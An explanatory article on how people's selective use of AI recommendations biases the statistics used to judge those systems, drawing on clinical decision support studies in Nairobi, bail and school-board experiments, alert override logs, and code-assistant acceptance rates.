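# Selective use of AI recommendations and the selection effects it creates

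## How a recommendation becomes a statistic

People use AI recommendations selectively when they follow some and not others, or when they consult the AI system in some cases and not others. A recommendation here is any output that a person may act on or ignore, such as a suggestion, an alert, a risk score with an implied action, or a proposed code edit. Doctors, judges, loan officers, programmers and drivers work with such outputs and usually make the final decision themselves.

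Their choices leave records, which hospitals, companies and researchers use to judge how good the system is. But the records mainly cover cases in which somebody asked the AI, looked at its answer or checked the result afterwards. Selection bias is the error that occurs when the cases an analyst can count differ systematically from the cases the conclusion is about. It can make a system look better or worse than it is, depending on which cases are missing.

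### When every case is known

Suppose an AI reviews 1,000 clinic visits for mistakes by the clinician, and a panel of physicians later determines whether each visit contained one.

| | Visit contained an error | Visit was sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI raised a flag | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| AI raised no flag | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The AI was right in 890 of the 1,000 visits, so its accuracy is 89%. Its sensitivity, the share of real errors that it flagged, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Its specificity, the share of sound visits that it did not flag, is 810 out of 900, or 90%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flags that were right, is 80 out of 170, or 47%. Its negative predictive value, the share of unflagged visits that were sound, is 810 out of 830, or 97.6%.

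All of these measures except accuracy are conditional probabilities. The conditional probability P(A | B) is the probability of A among the cases where B holds, and it equals P(A and B) / P(B). Sensitivity is P(flag | error) and positive predictive value is P(error | flag). People often confuse the two, which have the same 80 visits in the numerator but different denominators. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight problems of this kind to 30 physicians and 56 students. Between 65% and 93% of the participants got each problem wrong, and the physicians did not score significantly better than the students.

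The same paper cites a calculation by Germany's public health institute for a coronavirus rapid test with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. If 5 in 10,000 people carry the virus, 2.0% of positive results are correct, compared with 81.6% if 1,000 in 10,000 carry it. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* states more generally that sensitivity and specificity are fairly stable for a given test, while predictive values change with how common the condition is.

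These statistics therefore depend on who picks the cases. If clinicians brought the AI in the table only their more doubtful visits, and 30% of those contained an error instead of 10%, its positive predictive value would rise from 47% to 77% with no change to the AI. Case selection can also affect sensitivity, which would fall if the errors were unusually subtle.

### Six steps at which a case can drop out

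In practice, nobody knows the truth about every case. A case passes through six steps before it becomes part of a statistic: the person may consult the AI; the system may show a recommendation; the person accepts or overrides it; the resulting action may change the outcome; someone may record the outcome; and someone may report a failure.

AI Consult, a tool used at the Penda Health primary care clinics in Nairobi, provides real figures for all six. It passes the clinician's notes to a large language model, which comments on possible mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared visits to clinicians who had the tool with visits to clinicians who did not, nearly 40,000 in all. The authors work at Penda, the Nairobi county government and OpenAI, which makes the model and paid for the study.

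A case can be left out of the statistics before the AI has produced anything. In the first version of Penda's tool, from February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get comments, and they did so in about 60% of visits. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases, scored 85 of the responses 4 or 5 out of 5, and found none unsafe. The audit is good evidence about visits in which a clinician asked for comments, but it doesn't cover the other 40%. Clinicians may well have had reasons for asking when they did, such as a puzzling patient or a quiet hour.

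Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that it ran in the background of every visit. Clinicians no longer chose whether to ask, but a display rule now decided what they saw: a green tick for no concern, a yellow bell they could open or ignore, or a red pop-up they had to acknowledge before going on. A count of alerts leaves out the green visits, which can also contain errors. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of visits and found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of those where the tool's last response on the diagnosis was red and in 20.5% of those where it was green.

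Withholding a prediction also affects the person who would have seen it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which an AI withheld predictions that were likely to be wrong and told the clinician that it was abstaining. This reduced the harm from automation bias (following automated advice despite evidence that it is wrong), but it increased false negatives, which here meant decisions not to treat patients who needed treatment. An evaluation that counted only the predictions shown would miss those decisions.

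Once a recommendation is on the screen, the person accepts or overrides it, but this choice is hard to log. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red response unresolved. A high share could mean that clinicians never saw the alerts, did not read them, or read them and disagreed. At the start, the share was 35–40% for clinicians with the tool. It was about the same for colleagues without it, whose software logged the responses but did not show them. After coaching and peer comparison, the share fell to 20% among those with the tool.

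In a later randomised trial in the same network, an expert panel read the cases and judged about 92% of 1,000 red alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The acceptance rate is therefore 19.5% or 76.8%, depending on whether partly followed advice counts as accepted. Statistics on accepted advice leave out the cases where clinicians overrode it, including those where the advice was right.

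The clinician's action may then change what happens. In one visit that Korom and colleagues describe, a red alert led the clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic. An analyst who compares the alert with the final prescription finds no error, and could easily score the alert as a false alarm. The proper comparison is with the prescription the patient would have received without the alert. That prescription is a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened under the choice that nobody made. If someone takes a tablet for a headache and the headache is gone an hour later, nobody can observe how that person would have felt at that time without the tablet.

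The tool can prevent errors even in visits where it raises no alarm, and a count of errors caught by alerts leaves these out. The share of visits that started with a red response fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 45–50% among those without it, which suggests that clinicians with the tool had learned to avoid some mistakes before any warning.

Next, someone has to record the outcome. Penda phones patients eight days after a visit, and it reached 38.5% of those whose clinician had the tool. Of the patients reached, 3.8% said they were not feeling better. With no assumption about the patients who did not answer, the share not feeling better among all patients whose clinician had the tool could be anywhere from 1.5% to 63%.

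The assumptions an analyst can make depend on why the data are missing. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* uses the example of a weighing scale that fails more often on a soft surface than on a hard one. If someone recorded the surface each time, and failures are random within each type of surface, the readings are missing at random, and comparing readings taken on the same type of surface corrects the problem. If a scale instead shows an error whenever a person exceeds its weight limit, the readings are missing not at random, because whether a reading is missing depends on the weight itself. The remaining readings cannot show how heavy the missing people were.

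Some patients did not answer Penda's calls, and reweighting the answers may or may not correct for their absence. Reweighting by age works if young adults answer less often and age explains the whole gap, but no reweighting will work if the sickest patients are in hospital and cannot pick up. Response rates were almost identical with and without the tool, which is mildly reassuring for the comparison but does not show which situation applies. Korom and colleagues treat the result as exploratory. In lending and bail, the decision itself causes the missing data, since a refused loan has no repayment history. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

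The last step is the report of a failure, if anyone makes one. Staff filed 12 patient safety reports over the ten weeks of the study, seven about clinicians with the tool and five about clinicians without it. Even when the tool's final rating for treatment was green, the reviewing physicians found clinically meaningful treatment errors in a third of visits. Most of these errors presumably did no lasting harm, and the reporting system is meant for harm and near misses, so the 12 reports are not a count of errors. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds that incident counts need a measure of exposure, because a system in wider use has more chances to fail.

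Clinicians could also rate AI Consult's responses with a click. They rated 12.5% of the 155,450 responses and gave a thumbs-up to 94.5% of those. This means they approved of 12% of all responses, disapproved of 0.7% and left the rest unrated.

### Three questions that one number cannot settle

People use data on AI recommendations to answer three questions: how accurate the AI is over all cases, how well users perform when they have it, and how much its availability changes their performance compared with the same users working without it. Evidence on one of these questions is often presented as an answer to another.

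A model's accuracy when tested alone can differ greatly from the accuracy of people using it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people in the UK were given medical scenarios and randomly assigned to use either one of three language models, all since superseded, or whatever sources they would normally use. Given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high among people using their usual sources as among those using the models.

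In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users described their scenario incompletely. Many users then left the correct suggestion out of their final answer. Few studies measure enough to trace where accuracy is lost in this way. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found only five that measured clinicians' attitudes, actions and performance together.

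A small invented log from a clinic shows how one question can be answerable when the others are not. Every clinician there has access to the AI, which runs only on request. A panel later checks every final decision.

| | Visits | AI advice correct | Final decision correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician consulted the AI | 600 | 510 | 540 |
| Clinician did not consult it | 400 | no advice produced | 340 |

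People who had the AI made the correct decision in 880 of 1,000 visits, or 88%. The AI itself was right in 85% of the visits where someone asked it, but its accuracy over all 1,000 visits could be anywhere from 51% to 91%.

The log is equally consistent with the AI's availability having helped, made no difference or done harm. If the 400 visits in which clinicians didn't consult the AI would have gone the same way without it, the effect depends on how many of the other 600 they would have got right on their own. If they would have got 480 right, the AI raised the clinic's accuracy from 82% to 88%. If they would have got 540 right, it made no difference, and if they would have got 570 right, it lowered accuracy from 91% to 88%.

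The five-point difference between the rows, 90% correct with consultation and 85% without, is not a reliable measure of the AI's effect because of confounding, which occurs when some other factor influences both the use of the AI and the outcome. If clinicians consult it mostly in routine visits, when they have time, the top row will contain mostly easy cases. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains why more data of the same sort would not fix this. Analysts can rerun an AI on old cases, which would fill the empty cell in the table if the notes are complete, but they can't rerun a clinician who has already seen the advice. Human decisions also draw on "intangibles" that no one writes down.

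Even a randomised trial can need adjustment. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. But clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One supplied 329 patients with the AI and 24 without, while another supplied 90 with it and 585 without. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Unlike the raw rates, this estimate favours the tool, but it is also compatible with no effect. The panel's 92% approval of the red alerts is consistent with this result, because sound alerts need not produce a measurable difference in patient outcomes.

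Random assignment can sometimes reveal the effect of availability when the other two answers stay out of reach. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied bail hearings in Wisconsin, where judges received an algorithm's recommendation in a random selection of cases. When a judge demands cash bail, nobody learns how that person would have behaved if released without it, so nobody can count the unnecessary demands. But randomisation puts, on average, the same share of people who would have behaved well into both groups. If judges with the recommendation correctly release three fewer people in every hundred, they must be wrongly demanding bail from three more. In symbols, with p₀₁ for the share of cases where bail was unnecessary and p₀₀ for the share of correct releases:

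p₀₁(with AI) − p₀₁(without AI) = p₀₀(without AI) − p₀₀(with AI)

The court's records contain everything on the right-hand side. The argument assumes that the recommendation affects the defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if a judge told the defendant about the recommendation and the defendant acted differently as a result. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judges' decisions. They could give only a range for the algorithm's own accuracy, because when it favoured release and the judge demanded bail, there is no outcome to check its recommendation against.

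## How people decide which recommendations to follow

Records like those of the Wisconsin court show when a person departed from a recommendation, but rarely why. The reason matters because accepting a recommendation is a sign that it was correct only if people accept correct recommendations more often than wrong ones.

Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations and 80 are correct. One clinician, who knows things about the patients that the AI does not, accepts 72 of the correct recommendations and 4 of the wrong ones, so about 95% of the accepted recommendations are correct. A second clinician accepts every recommendation that arrives on a quiet morning and none on a busy afternoon. If this clinician ends up accepting half of the correct recommendations and half of the wrong ones, 40 of the 50 accepted recommendations are correct, which is 80%, the same share as among all 100.

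The first clinician is using private information, meaning knowledge about the case that the AI lacks, such as a bad reaction to a drug that nobody entered in the record. Other reasons for accepting or overriding are less helpful to someone reading the log later. People favour advice that agrees with what they already believe, so their acceptance is only as good a sign as their first opinion. They skip advice that takes effort to act on or interrupts them at a bad moment. After dismissing the same pop-up many times, they may dismiss the next one out of habit, without reading it.

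People may also reject sound advice because earlier advice was visibly wrong. Clinicians at Penda Health reported losing confidence in AI Consult after answers that didn't suit their clinics, such as a suggestion to prescribe a drug they couldn't get. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) cites these reports from a separate user study. These self-reports don't show how often a bad answer led someone to ignore a good one later.

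### Advice that fits what people already believe

Researchers have studied two biases that would produce opposite patterns in a log of people's decisions. Automation bias would lead people to follow automated advice whatever it recommends. Selective adherence would lead them to follow it mainly when it matches their beliefs, including stereotypes about the person the decision is about. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested for both biases in three experiments in the Netherlands.

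The participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and the others read that consultants had. Both groups read that the score was 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants who let that teacher go had followed the score over the written assessments.

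In studies 2 and 3, the researchers also varied that teacher's surname. Some participants saw a typical Dutch name, and others saw El Amrani, a common name among Dutch citizens of Moroccan background. The table gives the share of participants who followed the score. The last two columns include only participants of Dutch descent, 792 in study 2 and 1,203 in study 3.

| | Participants | Score from algorithm | Score from consultants | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
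|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | not varied | not varied |
| Study 2 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Study 3 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

None of the three studies found automation bias. About nine in ten participants went against the score whatever its source, and in study 3 they followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants. The first two studies combined were large enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points, so they could have missed a smaller one. The studies also tested only whether people defer more to a machine than to a human expert with the same message, and had no group that decided without a score.

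Selective adherence appeared only in study 2, where the odds of following a low score were 1.5 times as high when the teacher had a Moroccan name. The result is statistically significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.04), which counts only differences in the predicted direction, but not on a two-sided test (p = 0.08). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had also expected an algorithm to worsen the bias by making prejudice seem objective. Instead, the gap in adherence between the two names was smaller for the algorithm's score (one percentage point) than for the consultants' score (almost seven), although this difference could be due to chance.

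In study 3 the civil servants were less likely to let the teacher with the Moroccan name go. They answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used an algorithm with nationality as a risk factor and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants wary of both algorithms and discrimination. In support of this, participants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms did not respond significantly differently to the algorithm and the consultants. But study 3 also used a different population and a slightly different task, so the scandal is only one possible explanation.

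These experiments produced one borderline finding of selective adherence and one reversal, both on an invented task. The paper also cites Stevenson's observational work on real bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to accept low risk scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for black defendants. If judges do this, acceptance rates will differ between the groups even when the scores are equally accurate for both.

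### When the AI is wrong or gives no answer

To find out whether wrong advice changes people's decisions, researchers need to know what the same people decide without advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* measured this in an experiment where 259 clinicians in nine US states judged written cases of acute respiratory failure. The common causes of this condition are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have several at once, and each needs its own treatment.

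Every clinician first judged three cases without AI. For the next six, about half the clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions, including the wrong ones. The others saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. The table covers only the conditions for which the second group would get that message.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
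|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The fall from 62% to 50% is automation bias, since these clinicians did worse with wrong advice than with none. The Dutch results are consistent with this. A school board member can easily justify ignoring a score when a written assessment clearly points the other way, but a clinician facing a hard diagnosis may have no evidence that clear to weigh against a prediction.

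Withholding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when those predictions were shown. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had all ticked a box confirming that it was not one. The predictions still shown may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Because the cases without AI always came first, tiredness or practice could also explain part of the change.

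The effect may shrink with experience. The rate of missed treatments rose 13 percentage points from its starting level among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool, and 2 points among those who had. The experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

Developers usually estimate the benefit of withholding predictions by simulation, assuming that people will decide the withheld cases as they would without any AI. Under that assumption, the clinicians' rate of missed treatments in this experiment would have been 31%, but it was 42%.

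When an AI gives no advice on some cases, this can also change how people treat the advice they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either advised on every decision or gave no advice on a random subset. The advice was equally good in both conditions. With the AI that skipped some decisions, people who rated their own financial expertise highly accepted more of the advice they got, while people who rated it low tended to accept less.

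The researchers attribute this to the effort of comparing each piece of advice with one's own judgement. When the AI advised every time, the self-rated experts accepted its advice less often as the session went on, although all of the advice was appropriate and nobody learned whether it had been right. An acceptance rate can therefore rise or fall after a company changes its rule for when to show advice, even if the quality of the advice stays the same.

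### Why people who override advice learn little about it

Users could correct their habits if they knew how good the advice they rejected was, but they often do not find out. Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* describes a mathematical model of the consequences by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan, two professors of management science. In the model, a decision maker supervises a machine that gives advice, such as whether to perform a biopsy. If the decision maker orders the biopsy, the result shows whether the machine was right, and the decision maker's trust in it rises or falls. Without a biopsy, there is no result, so trust does not change.

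Suppose the machine recommends a biopsy for 200 patients. The doctor agrees in 100 cases and sends the other 100 patients home. Of the patients biopsied, 60 turn out to have the disease, so in the doctor's experience the machine's biopsy recommendations are right 60% of the time. That figure would be the same whether 5 or 50 of the patients sent home had the disease.

In the model, some decision makers never settle whether the machine is better than they are, and they keep overruling it regularly without dismissing it altogether. Others may come to believe that the machine is better than they are when it is not. Both results can occur even if people don't mistrust the machine. The model is theoretical, and real doctors do sometimes learn that they missed a disease. But they learn this late, and only for some patients, so a clinician's long experience with a tool may be a poor guide to the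 quality of the advice they usually ignore.

### What an override log contains

Hospitals have logged how clinicians respond to computer alerts for years, and the logs often include the clinician's reason. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules rather than machine learning, but clinicians face the same choice to accept or override them.

Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, analysed an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. When a primary care doctor opened the patient's chart, the alert popped up with ready-made orders for a drug and a blood test. To continue, the doctor had to accept the alert, postpone it to the next visit or give a reason for overriding it. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (59.6%) and postponed another 182 (14.6%).

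| Reason logged for the override | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 |
| Will review chart | 188 |
| Will discuss with patient | 179 |
| Will order different dose | 11 |
| Other | 81 |

In 650 of the 742 overrides (88%), the doctor chose one of the first three reasons, none of which involves disagreeing with the advice. Doctors had often not yet spoken to the patient when the chart opened. One typed, "Never met him yet. This field is too early". Doctors who added comments sometimes had private information that counted against the advice, such as a patient's earlier swelling reaction to the recommended type of drug. Others wrote that a specialist was managing the patient's condition.

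An override therefore doesn't always mean that the alert was wrong. In a randomised trial of this alert, some doctors saw it, while for others the software only logged when it would have appeared. Among patients whose doctors saw the alert, 49.9% received an order in line with the recommendation, compared with 34.6% of the other patients. Blood pressure also fell significantly more in the group whose doctors saw it. Some doctors probably dismissed the pop-up and then placed a similar order later in the visit. The alert improved treatment, but an analyst who scored each override as a false alarm would have counted 742 errors.

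Acceptance wasn't a clear sign of what doctors intended either. When doctors accepted a ready-made order, it went into a basket to be signed, and they signed only about a third of these orders. Samal and colleagues also found four cases in which a doctor seems to have signed a drug order by mistake. One was discovered when a patient wrote to ask about a blood pressure drug that was on their medication list but that they had never taken.

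#### Habit or knowledge

Doctors and other prescribers can override so many alerts that an override gives almost no information about the individual alert. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that prescribers at a hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023.

There were good reasons to override many of the alerts. Only 9.7% were for the exact drug listed as the patient's allergy, and the rest were for related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts. This assumes that patients who had received a drug had tolerated it, which the administration records alone do not show.

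Prescribers overrode 98.8% of alerts when the patient had no record of receiving the drug, and 98.9% when the patient had such a record. The first rate should have been far lower if prescribers were overriding alerts because they knew that the patient tolerated the drug. They also overrode 98.5% of alerts when the recorded allergic reaction was potentially life-threatening. Some prescribers may have known about treatment at other hospitals, but such small differences suggest that prescribers overrode most alerts out of habit, including many for which the override happened to be right.

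The logged reasons do not reliably show why physicians override alerts. The most common, at 42.8%, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". Only 0.4% of overrides were attributed to incorrect allergy information. Physicians at the hospital told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect these alerts and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option.

In other logs, the response does vary with the case, but the cause is unclear. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers, including ibuprofen. Clinicians accepted 96.1% of the alerts for patients with no earlier prescription for such a drug. They accepted 70.8% if the last prescription was more than 409 days old and 25.1%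 if it was more recent. The researchers chose the 409-day boundary after looking at the data, so the difference between the last two groups may be smaller elsewhere. The boundary does not affect the comparison between patients with and without an earlier prescription.

A clinician who renews a familiar prescription may know that the patient does well on it, or may be acting out of habit. Even knowing the patient might help less than it seems, because one of the drug's dangers is bleeding in the stomach or upper gut after long use at high doses, and a patient who has felt fine so far can still be at risk.

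Depending on how a study defines acceptance, some accepted alerts may have had no influence on what the clinician ordered. Massmann and colleagues counted an alert as accepted if the clinician dropped the painkiller, changed the dose or ordered something else, including an opioid. Opioids made up 43% of the responses when the original order came from a standard bundle of orders, and 9% otherwise. The researchers infer that patients with a bundle would probably have received the opioid anyway. The alert also removed the painkiller by default, which made accepting the alert easier than rejecting it.

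Inappropriate and justified overrides look the same in the log, so reviewers have to use other information, usually the patient's chart, to tell them apart. Masud and colleagues cite earlier research of this kind, which found that inappropriate overrides were associated with a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from drugs.

### Three studies of one tool

At Penda Health, physicians have judged both the AI's advice and the clinicians' responses to it. Three studies cover two versions of the tool, AI Consult, and their results are easy to confuse.

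#### The 2024 record review

In the first study, clinicians used the version they had to request with a button in 36,670 of 78,366 visits (46.8%) from July to September 2024. This is lower than the roughly 60% that Korom and colleagues report for the same version, perhaps because use was still rising. By September, use ranged from about 41% of visits at one clinic to 81% at another.

A panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of the visits in which clinicians had asked for the tool's fullest form of feedback. They compared the clinician's notes before the request, the AI's response and the final notes. Clinicians had changed their notes in response to the AI in 552 visits (38%), and 194 of those changes were major. The panel found that the advice agreed with local guidelines in almost all visits.

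The panel judged that 115 responses contained a potentially harmful recommendation. Clinicians adopted 67 of these (58%), 25 fully and 42 partly. The clinicians' first notes contained a safety risk in 547 visits, and after the AI's advice they removed or reduced the risk in 118 of them (22%). Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice. If that were true in general, a clinician's acceptance of a recommendation would be a reason to suspect it was harmful.

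The gap is too large to be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the 58% runs from about 49% to 67%. But the two percentages measure different things. Beneficial advice counted as used only if the clinician changed a risky plan, whereas harmful advice counted as adopted if it was reflected in the final notes, even if the clinician had changed nothing. The researchers later checked the 37 responses rated as major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who ignored the AI would therefore appear to have adopted every harmful endorsement of this kind and none of the helpful corrections.

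Nobody has reported how many of the 78 minor concerns were similar, but across all 115 responses, about a third of the concerns were that the AI had failed to mention an important possible diagnosis. A clinician can go along with that omission by doing nothing. Most visits had only one reviewer, and a single reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. Clinicians may also have planned some of their changes before asking the AI. Follow-up found no patient harmed by the harmful recommendations.

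The comparison therefore suggests that clinicians did not reliably filter out bad advice, but it cannot establish that they prefer it. In one visit, a clinician followed a harmful recommendation and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic. Clinicians also kept to a risky plan in 362 visits despite helpful guidance from the AI.

#### The 2025 comparison of clinicians

The second study, by Korom and colleagues, covers the redesigned tool, which ran automatically. Clinicians at first left many red alerts unresolved, so Penda's staff reviewed the alerts, thought most of them were sound, and went to the clinics to see what was happening.

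Much of the problem was effort and timing. When many clinicians were online at once, the AI's responses arrived too late to be useful. Some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had left to collect medicines. In earlier tests, clinicians had found it awkward to take back a plan they had just explained to a patient.

Penda's engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Coaches encouraged clinicians to write notes during the visit, and managers told each clinician how their rate of unresolved red alerts ranked among their peers. As that rate fell, the tool's effect on quality grew. In the first month, treatment errors were 4.3% less common among clinicians with the tool than among those without it, a difference that could be chance. Afterwards, they were 12.7% less common. Diagnostic errors were 6.4% less common in the first month and 16.0% less common afterwards.

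Penda also adjusted the AI's instructions during the first month, so better advice may explain part of the improvement. The rest presumably came from faster responses, new routines and social pressure. These affect how often clinicians accept advice of any quality, so the rate of unresolved alerts can't show whether accuracy improved. The rate also depends on how the AI rates the notes, so a clinician could lower it by rewording the notes without changing the care. The independent physicians who counted errors also worked from the notes.

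Clinicians differed widely in how many alerts they resolved. Towards the end of the study, those who resolved the most left almost none red, while those who resolved the fewest were getting worse again. An average over the whole staff doesn't show this difference, and the average can shift when different clinicians are on duty.

The physicians' ratings also give an idea of whether the unresolved alerts were right. They found a treatment error in 68.1% of visits that ended with a red rating for treatment, compared with 33.6% of those that ended green. Treatment plans that stayed red were therefore worse overall, but the physicians saw no meaningful error in nearly a third of them. For the choice of tests, the error rates were 29.4% for red and 30.7% for green, so ignoring a red alert there seems to have done little harm. These figures are rough because physicians who rated the same visit agreed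 only moderately better than chance, and they include visits in which the clinician never saw the alert.

#### The 2026 randomised trial

In the third study, Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the redesigned tool. Unlike the 2025 rollout, the trial added no incentives to follow the advice. The expert panel that approved about 92% of 1,000 red alerts also judged whether clinicians were justified in following or not following the advice. It found their decisions justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716.

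This verdict is much harsher than you would expect from the acceptance figures. Clinicians followed the advice at least partly in 768 cases and refused it outright in only 232. Even if the panel judged all 232 refusals unjustified, the other 484 unjustified decisions must have come from cases in which the clinician followed at least some of the advice. Presumably many of these clinicians left out a part that mattered, and a log that counts partial acceptance as acceptance would record their cases as successes.

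The tool still improved what clinicians wrote. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were 1.71 times as high with the tool for treatment plans and 1.74 times as high for diagnoses. But treatment failure rates hardly differed (2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it, before adjustment). The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. After adjustment, their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

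## Acceptance rate and accuracy

In the Nairobi studies, physicians judged the AI's advice case by case. Companies that make AI tools rarely have such judgments for more than a small sample, but they log which recommendations users accept and often treat a high acceptance rate as a sign of quality.

### One acceptance rate, many accuracies

Let q be the share of all recommendations shown that are correct. Let a be the chance that a user accepts a correct recommendation, and b the chance that the user accepts a wrong one. Of every 100 recommendations, 100q are correct, and the user accepts 100qa of them. The other 100(1 − q) are wrong, and the user accepts 100(1 − q)b of them. This gives

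acceptance rate = qa + (1 − q)b

accuracy among accepted = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

The three invented code assistants in this table all have an acceptance rate of 34%.

| | q | a | b | Correct and accepted, per 100 shown | Wrong and accepted, per 100 shown | Accuracy among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 30 | 4 | 88% |
| Assistant B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 28 | 6 | 82% |
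| Assistant C | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 20.4 | 13.6 | 60% |

Assistant A is right 1.5 times as often as assistant B, but B's users accept a larger share of the correct suggestions they get, so the two assistants have the same acceptance rate. Assistant C is exactly as accurate as A, but its users resemble the clinician who accepted every suggestion on a quiet morning. The acceptance rate alone puts no limit on q, because if a and b are both 0.34, the acceptance rate is 34% for any value of q.

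Checking only the accepted suggestions can leave an assistant's overall accuracy very uncertain. Suppose reviewers examine all 34 suggestions that users accepted from assistant A and find 30 correct and 4 wrong. The 66 rejected suggestions could all be wrong or all be correct, so q, the share of all 100 suggestions that are correct, could be anywhere from 30% to 96%. The reviewers would have to check rejected suggestions too to narrow that range.

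Dividing the correct acceptances by the wrong ones gives a simpler formula:

odds that an accepted recommendation is correct = q / (1 − q) × a / b

Among the suggestions that assistant A's users accept, the odds are 1.5 × 5, or 7.5 correct suggestions for each wrong one. The users' judgement affects these odds only through the ratio a / b. If they became half as likely to accept each suggestion, whether correct or wrong, the acceptance rate would fall to 17% but accuracy among accepted suggestions would stay at 88%.

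*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, which b measures, and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, which 1 − a measures. It also notes that people can do well with an accurate system merely by complying with it. Someone who accepts everything from a system that is right 95% of the time has an acceptance rate of 100% and accuracy of 95%, but has shown no ability to spot errors.

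### What code assistants count

Most of the public data on acceptance rates comes from code assistants. Most commonly, the assistant shows a suggestion in grey at the cursor when the programmer pauses. The programmer presses Tab to accept it, and presses Escape or keeps typing to reject it. Correctness is harder to define for code than for a diagnosis, because code can run without errors and still not be what the programmer wanted. For q, a suggestion counts as correct if it does what the programmer needs at that point.

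Companies track several measures besides the acceptance rate. The first three definitions below come from *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026), a study of JetBrains' code editors. The last comes from *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022), a study of GitHub Copilot by its makers.

| Measure | What it counts | Divided by |
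|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Suggestions the user accepted | Suggestions shown |
| Cancel rate | Suggestions the user dismissed with Escape, a mouse click or a cursor movement | Suggestions shown |
| Ratio of completed code | Characters inserted by accepting suggestions | All characters written |
| Persistence rate | Accepted suggestions still in the code after a set time | Accepted suggestions |

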